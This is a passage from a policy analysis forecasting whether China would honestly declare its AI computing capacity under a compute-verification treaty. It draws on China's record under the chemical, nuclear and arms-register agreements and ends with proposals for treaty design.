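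The national total would be a poor declaration even in a consistent unit, because it does not show whether the capacity comes from a few new chips or many old ones, or how the chips are connected. Connection matters because 10,000 chips in one cluster can train a much larger model than the same chips scattered among a hundred offices. A treaty would also need to fix its own unit, since the current one may change again. Companies increasingly charge for AI by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, and the Shanghai government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026) describes a move towards measuring performance the same way. Tokens measure how much people use AI, which depends on the model as well as the chips.

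Chinese officials must have far more detail than they publish. According to CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, a national platform for monitoring and allocating computing power had connected 1.37 million of the country's 1.88 million PFLOPS, or about 73 per cent, by the end of March. Eight regional hubs held more than 80 per cent of the national total. Provinces collect figures as well. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) counts 284 working data centres at the end of 2025, with 65.51 EFLOPS of AI computing power (one EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS). This is only 4 per cent of the national total, surprisingly little for a province that ranks second on a national index of computing power, so Jiangsu may still use the old unit.

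So China could probably draw up a first list of its large civil data centres fairly quickly. The United States might find this harder, because private companies own most of its AI infrastructure and measure it in different ways, and there is no national total. China also plans to reach 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030, partly with clusters of 100,000 or more AI chips. Those clusters would be among the hardest sites to leave off a list without anyone noticing.

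### The compute that would be hardest to include

Military and security agencies would be reluctant to reveal their clusters. A list of locations could help an enemy choose targets, and a list of chips could help it estimate the agencies' AI capabilities. It is unclear whether the published Chinese totals include these clusters. Scher and colleagues would require states to declare them, but would allow more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreign inspectors at sensitive sites. If a treaty exempted military clusters altogether, a government could move a training run into one.

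Companies might not declare chips that reached China despite American export controls, because the serial numbers could lead American investigators to the middlemen who supplied them. The CyberWire reports that a US official said Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips, which the controls bar from China, were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, though the official's claim is not proof. The owner of such chips may have hidden them from Beijing as well, so China's declaration could be incomplete even if the government had not decided to cheat. A treaty could offer an amnesty or accept chip counts without serial numbers, but without the numbers inspectors would lose the best way to tell whether someone had shown them the same chips twice.

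Even a complete and honest declaration by China could leave out computing capacity that its companies rent abroad. Under the draft treaty, each state declares the clusters in its own territory, so if a Chinese company rents 5,000 chips in Malaysia, they belong in Malaysia's register. Other governments would know how much capacity Chinese developers can use only if host countries also reported their large foreign customers. In November the United States tightened its rules on chips in overseas data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, which gives those companies another reason to conceal such arrangements.

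### China's terms for verification

China does not appear to have taken a public position on declaring compute. The closest statement is a passage on nuclear disarmament in its April 2026 report to the NPT members. In it, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs writes that verification measures should not be developed "away from the specific treaties", that states should not seek a universal template for them, and that verification should be balanced and non-discriminatory.

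For AI, this would mean agreeing on the limits first and then designing inspections to fit them. Many researchers would prefer to start on verification now. Harack and colleagues argue that early investment in verification could make possible agreements that governments would otherwise reject. The two views are easier to reconcile than they seem, because China also supports technical research on nuclear verification and says it has studied the subject for years. China would probably object less to joint experiments than to a finished inspection system designed by others.

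The same report argues that the states with the largest nuclear arsenals have a "special and primary responsibility" to disarm. China could make a similar argument about compute and ask the United States to declare first. The Star cites estimates that the United States has 50 to 75 per cent of the world's compute capacity.

Chinese experts already complain about unequal disclosure. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai criticises an American export rule that would require buyers of more than 1,000 chips to reveal sensitive details of their data centres, calling it "a largely one-way transparency requirement". This is an academic view, not the government's, but the complaint has some merit, and a treaty requiring both China and the United States to declare their chips would address it.

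On AI, China has focused on who should make the rules. In July 2026 it and other founding members signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, such as making AI safe, fair and beneficial, but no declarations or inspections. In September a foreign ministry spokesman stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua. After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, another spokesperson said that nobody should form "closed and exclusive" circles, the Chinese outlet Yicai reported. China would probably object in the same way to a compute treaty that Washington drafted with its allies and then presented to it.

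Talks between the two governments have moved faster than this rhetoric suggests. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that Beijing announced an AI dialogue after a summit in May, though Washington issued no matching statement at first. The two sides held the first session in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

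Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before their release, and to do so before the next summit in November. However, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) notes that President Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails for fear of losing America's lead. The United States, like China, is therefore an obstacle to a treaty. After the most recent summit, Bessent announced that both leaders wanted humans involved in any major military action that uses AI, but *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how this would work.

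The incident channel is the closest of these steps to a declaration, but a government would use it only after something had gone wrong, and could decide for itself what was serious enough to report.

China would also have to decide which body is responsible for the declaration. Asia Society lists the industry ministry, the planning commission, the foreign ministry, the security services and the armed forces among the bodies with a stake in AI talks, and finds that none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of advanced models. That would seriously hamper reports on training runs, which need someone able to judge what a model can do. Counting chips is closer to work the industry ministry already does. For chemical declarations, China has long had a joint meeting of 17 departments to settle disputes among them.

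## What the treaty record predicts about Chinese compute declarations

No treaty has required China to declare its AI compute, so a forecast has to start from China's conduct under other agreements. That record can support three conclusions: that China would comply, that it would leave out what matters most or stop reporting, and that weapons treaties are a poor guide to AI.

### The argument that China would comply

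The optimistic argument is that China would declare its data centres much as it declares its chemical plants. China files the declarations that the Chemical Weapons Convention requires and receives more OPCW inspections than any other state. Most AI compute, like the chemical industry, belongs to civilian companies.

The number of inspections mostly reflects the size of China's chemical industry, and no outsider knows whether its list of plants is complete. But according to the OPCW's lists, China's recent filings were on time, and in 2024 OPCW inspectors recorded no serious unresolved doubt at any industrial plant in the world. The evidence therefore supports the narrower claim that China files on time and that the public record shows no serious mismatch at the plants it declares.

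The claim that compute is civil is harder to defend. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. Inspectors could not tell China's civil data centres from its military ones by looking at them. This matters less if a treaty counts all chips regardless of use. If it covered only "civil" compute, the comparison with chemical plants would be much weaker.

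The inference from chemical plants to data centres is the most doubtful. A factory that makes flame retardants has little strategic value, so China loses little when foreigners inspect it. But AI is at the centre of China's rivalry with the United States. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, and quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins".

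The case for optimism about Chinese compute declarations is convincing for large commercial data centres under a binding treaty, but weak for military clusters and for chips that China was not supposed to have. Optimists can point out that China has also let inspectors into a uranium enrichment plant and a new type of reactor, which matter more than flame retardants, and that it already publishes a national total for AI compute. However, China chose which nuclear facilities to offer, and the national total doesn't show where the chips are or who uses them.

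### The argument that China would leave out what matters

Pessimists point out that China stopped reporting its civil plutonium stock just as it began to build a large plutonium industry. They argue that AI compute is already strategic, so China would omit the most important parts from its declarations or soon stop filing them.

There is good reason not to apply the plutonium case directly to a binding compute treaty. China's plutonium reports were voluntary and brought it nothing in return, since it could read the other states' figures whether or not it published its own. Under a compute treaty, China would be in breach if it stopped filing, and it might lose access to American declarations. But the plutonium reports had been voluntary and unrewarded for almost 20 years, so those conditions don't explain why China stopped when it did.

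Supercomputers are a closer parallel to AI. A Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that submissions to the Top500 ranking had "halted indefinitely" because of trade friction with the United States (*China’s supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*). Washington had by then put at least 12 Chinese organisations connected with supercomputing on an export blacklist. Jack Dongarra, the ranking's co-founder, speculated to Ling, a reporter for the same newspaper, that holding first place might provoke further American restrictions. China also publishes its own list of its top 100 machines, but insideHPC (2025) reports that it omits several exascale computers (those capable of at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second) that experts believe China has.

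In June 2026 China returned to the top of the TOP500 ranking with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen that performed 2.198 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). This counts against the idea that China hides everything strategic. But LineShine has no specialised AI chips, and it uses Chinese-designed processors, so China had less to fear from American sanctions in disclosing it. Fortune (2026) reported that it was the only Chinese machine among the world's five publicly verified exascale computers. By November China had 18 systems in the ranking and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). China very probably has many more machines that would qualify, so it seems to have disclosed an achievement while leaving much of the rest undisclosed.

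Pessimists also have to explain what China would gain by omitting a large data centre, since Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies probably already know where the large ones are. China is more likely to omit the number and type of chips inside them, chips smuggled past American export controls, small sites and military clusters.

China once suspended its arms trade reports because of a dispute over Taiwan, not secrecy. After the UN set up its Register of Conventional Arms, China reported its arms imports and exports every year until the United States began listing its own sales to Taiwan. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says this forced China to suspend its reports, and that it resumed them in 2007 after the United States stopped listing those sales. The Arms Control Association gives the same reason and dates the suspension to 1998. China missed another report in 2021, but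 so did the United States. SIPRI notes that neither explained why and that late reports are common.

China has interrupted its voluntary reports on plutonium, supercomputers and arms sales, although it says it has reported its military spending, also voluntarily, every year since 2007. The pessimistic argument is therefore strong for a voluntary compute register, but for a binding treaty it is mainly a reason for caution about what China's declarations contain.

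### The argument that the record predicts little

Sceptics doubt that this record can support any forecast. There are few cases, and China accepted these treaties because their terms suited it. Technology, China's leadership and its rivalry with the United States have also changed since it joined them.

China has filed more than 50 chemical declarations and more than 30 biological reports, but these amount to few independent cases, because an office that files a form one year will probably file it again the next. The number of separate Chinese decisions about whether to disclose something is closer to ten.

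Because China chose which treaties to join, its record under them is a poor guide to whether it would join a new one, but a better guide to how it would behave after joining. China would join a compute treaty only if it found the terms acceptable, so the treaties it has already accepted are the right comparison. The comparison fails if the treaty later becomes more burdensome than China expected, as the plutonium guidelines apparently did.

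Su and Jia (2025), two scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue in detail against using nuclear precedents for AI in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, whose title refers to a "nuclear analogy trap". They say that nuclear technology came out of secret, centralised laboratories and depends on scarce materials, whereas AI spreads through open-source software and has uses that nobody can list in advance. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is but not where it is, while nobody can be sure of either with AI. Su and Jia also reject comparisons with the Cold War, because the Chinese and American economies depend on each other and many other countries and organisations now matter.

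These are good reasons not to copy the IAEA for AI, but weaker reasons to ignore China's filing record, because a compute register would cover chips and buildings, the part of AI that most resembles nuclear material. Su and Jia themselves suggest that regulators should control the components that let AI spread instead of its final uses. A chip register would fit that approach, although they don't propose one and consider American export controls counterproductive.

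Xi Jinping's leadership seems to have mattered less than one might expect. China has kept filing its chemical declarations and biological reports since he took power in late 2012. Rivalry with the United States is harder to dismiss as a factor, because the plutonium and supercomputer reports both stopped as relations were getting worse.

The best reply to the sceptics is that officials who negotiate a treaty must make some forecast, and China's past conduct is better evidence than none. China's filings under its own arms control treaties are also surely a better guide to its behaviour than German conduct between the wars, which some people use instead. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that Beijing wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat and would like a stronger rival to slow down. They put the chance that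 any treaty would limit the most advanced work in autocracies at "essentially zero". They base this largely on China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor compliance with arms control.

Dodge and Hochberg make the stronger point that the same AI model can write a legal brief or a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector who counts the equipment could not tell which it was doing. This shows that an honest declaration might reveal too little, but it is not evidence that China would file a false one.

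### A worked example: how much one lapse should count

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would keep filing compute declarations once they became burdensome. She then learns that China stopped filing its plutonium reports, and judges that a state that would quit compute declarations is twice as likely to have done this as a state that would continue them.

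Imagine 100 states in China's position, of which 60 would continue and 40 would quit. If 30 per cent of the states that would continue had a lapse like the plutonium one, that makes 18. At twice the rate, 60 per cent of the states that would quit had one, which makes 24. Of the 42 states with a lapse, 18 would continue, so the chance falls to about 43 per cent. In general, the new chance is

p ÷ (p + r(1 − p)),

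where p is the original chance and r is how many times likelier the lapse is from a state that would quit.

| How many times likelier the lapse is from a quitter | Chance that China continues |
|---|---|
| 1 (the lapse reveals nothing) | 60% |
| 1.2 | 56% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 33% |

The right row depends on the type of agreement. For a voluntary register, a factor of two or three seems reasonable, because the plutonium reports were also voluntary. For a binding treaty with inspections, a factor above 1.5 would be hard to justify, because China has kept making its binding chemical declarations over the same years.

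The forecaster could easily count the same evidence twice. If she already knew about the plutonium reports when she chose 60 per cent, she should not lower the figure again because of them. The supercomputer ranking lapse may have the same cause as the plutonium one, a growing wariness of the United States, so she should not treat it as wholly separate evidence and halve the odds again, which would take the chance from 43 to 27 per cent. She should also count good conduct. If punctual chemical filing is 1.5 times as likely from a state that would continue as from one that would not, the chance rises from 43 to 53 per cent.

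### The forecast, part by part

China could file every form on time and still leave out its military clusters, which a single probability of compliance would not show. The table assumes a treaty that requires both China and the United States to declare their compute and allows routine inspections, and its confidence ratings are judgements rather than calculations.

| Part of the forecast | Cases that bear on it | What to expect | Confidence |
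|---|---|---|---|
| Joining | The three weapons treaties; the test ban treaty, signed but not ratified | Possible, if China helps write the terms | Low |
| Filing on time | Chemical declarations; biological reports | Yes, perhaps after a slow start | High |
| Civil completeness | Chemical plants; the undeclared pharmaceutical factory; the list of nuclear facilities | Most large data centres, but not all small sites or smuggled chips | Medium |
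| Military coverage | Defence laboratories; warheads; the alleged biological programme | Very little that is useful in a war | Fairly high |
| Admitting inspectors | OPCW visits; the gas-cooled reactor; the Additional Protocol without visits | Yes at declared civil sites; doubtful elsewhere | High for declared civil sites, low elsewhere |
| Continuing once reports become costly | Plutonium; supercomputers; the arms register | About an even chance | Low |

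**Whether China joins** an AI treaty depends as much on the United States as on China itself. Daley argues that a country has no reason to warn its rival of what it is doing if it expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. The country behind may welcome an exchange of such information. Dodge and Hochberg also think China's lag makes it keener on a treaty, though they consider this a reason to refuse one. An international AI agency is more likely to begin with American allies and without China, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. If so, China would face rules it had no part in writing, which it usually resents.

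China has historically preferred broad statements of intent and rules of behaviour in arms control, while the United States has preferred numerical limits and detailed verification, according to *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019). The agreements of 2026, including the one on military AI that Udinmwen describes, look closer to China's preference. In September the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Lonergan classes the AI dialogue and the incident channel as confidence-building measures because neither comes with verification or enforcement. CNAS (2022) also cites discouraging historical research, which found that weapons able to ensure dominance tend to be hard to regulate.

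The safest prediction is that China would **file on time**, since it has long experience of doing so and its industry ministry already collects figures on computing power. The first declarations might still arrive late, as China first sent the OPCW information on its chemical defences five years after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. A register that states must update every 90 days would also be more work than China's two main chemical filings a year.

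**The completeness of civil compute declarations** is harder to predict because nobody outside China can confirm that its chemical declarations are complete. The omission of the pharmaceutical factory where nitrogen mustard spilled was probably an oversight. Smuggled chips could also be missing from a compute declaration without Beijing's knowledge.

**Military coverage** will probably be poor unless the treaty spells out exactly what states must declare. China declares its defence chemistry laboratories because the convention requires it and because declaring them reveals little. An AI cluster that helps to plan operations is more like a warhead stockpile, whose size China does not disclose. Chinese scholars offer little reason to expect fuller declarations. Ding and Jiang (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, recommend that China greatly strengthen its own AI-enabled forces while promoting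 global rules for military AI. If officials agree with them, China could campaign for limits on how armies use AI without disclosing how much computing power its own army has.

**Admitting inspectors** should be manageable at declared civil sites, where China has decades of practice. Negotiators would argue over how many visits to allow and how intrusive they could be. Daley recalls that in 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests and Washington wanted seven. Both figures were political judgments about how much doubt to accept, not seismological estimates, and the treaty the two governments eventually agreed left out underground tests. China already benefits from a national cap on most chemical inspections and would probably want a similar one for data centres. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties (2023)* expected states in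 general to resist burdensome checks on AI because they gave it a low priority, though it thought this could change as the risks became more pressing. By 2026 states gave AI a higher priority, but the secrets they would want to protect from inspectors had also become more valuable.

The record is most worrying on whether China **keeps reporting once doing so is against its interests**, though some lapses ended. China resumed its arms reports after about nine years, and a Chinese machine led the Top500 supercomputer list again after nine years. China sent its last plutonium report in September 2017. A nine-year gap would make a register of AI chips almost useless, because the chips are short-lived.

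### Lessons for a treaty

China has been more reliable with binding declarations than with voluntary ones, so a compute treaty should make declarations binding. That is not enough on its own, because China's safeguards agreement with the IAEA is binding but still lets China remove a facility from the list of those it covers. A compute treaty should let a state remove a data centre only after inspectors have confirmed that the chips are gone. It should also require any state that suspends its reports to announce this and give a reason, which China did not do when it stopped reporting on its plutonium.

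Under a reciprocal arrangement, a state would receive the others' declarations only while it filed its own, so China would have something to lose by stopping. Daley suggests graduated penalties for violations, such as extra inspections or the suspension of market access. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes a direct form of reciprocity under the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. China would find it hard to dismiss such an arrangement as one-way transparency, but it would also have an excuse to stop if the United States stopped first.

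Negotiators should settle how a compute register refers to Taiwan before anyone files a declaration. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, so the register could hardly leave it out. If the register named Taiwan in a way that Beijing took as recognition of a separate state, China might suspend its reports, as it did with the arms register in the 1990s.

Giving military sites a limited exemption that both sides observe would be better than requiring full coverage that neither follows. The treaty could let each state keep a fixed number of chips at undisclosed sites, and other governments could compare that number with what they know of chip production and sales. Scher and colleagues mention another option, treating all AI data centres as military facilities because of the threat they could pose. That would end arguments about which sites are civil but would probably make China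 and the United States much warier of inspectors.

Every check also has a drawback for the state that accepts it. Daley describes a vicious circle: a state that fears espionage restricts what monitors can see, the restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring. He wants systems that report whether a state complied without revealing anything else, and that let the inspected state check what the monitors collected. He admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a government determined to spy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* proposes a simpler system in which inspectors visit only the largest clusters and check randomly chosen chips or racks for tampering with remote monitors.

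China's declarations would need independent checks even if China were honest, because no state can prove by itself that its list is complete. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found that international organisations used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The researchers recommend a new AI organisation that would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services. Unusual readings would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so that no government would have to accuse another.

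That proposal addresses a weakness in the Chemical Weapons Convention, where the United States has doubted China's declarations for years but has never requested a challenge inspection. China would be hard to persuade, since it opposed even the OPCW's team for identifying who used chemical weapons in Syria. False alarms would make it harder. A treaty could begin with automatic requests for an explanation and allow a visit only if the explanation was unsatisfactory.

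The same researchers found that all ten clauses in their data that protect states' own satellites and other surveillance from interference were in bilateral treaties, as were all seven bans on concealment. Both kinds of clause would be useful in a compute treaty, however many states joined, because they would let the United States and China keep watching each other's data centres from space if either stopped reporting.

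The inspectors would also need funding and skills. The OPCW has had to plan a pause in its work because members, above all the United States, paid late. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' salaries at the OPCW and IAEA at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If the new organisation paid OPCW or IAEA salaries, the companies it inspected could hire away its best people.

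Governments can start testing verification methods before they agree on a treaty. Scientists from different countries spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and negotiators later built much of that work into the test ban treaty. AI changes too fast for that timetable, so Daley proposes short, repeated trials, perhaps unofficial at first. Tsinghua University's security centre and the Brookings Institution in Washington have already held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI since October 2019 and have each published three reports on terminology, according to Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*. Chinese and American engineers could next count the chips in one data centre in each country and compare the results with the owners' declarations.
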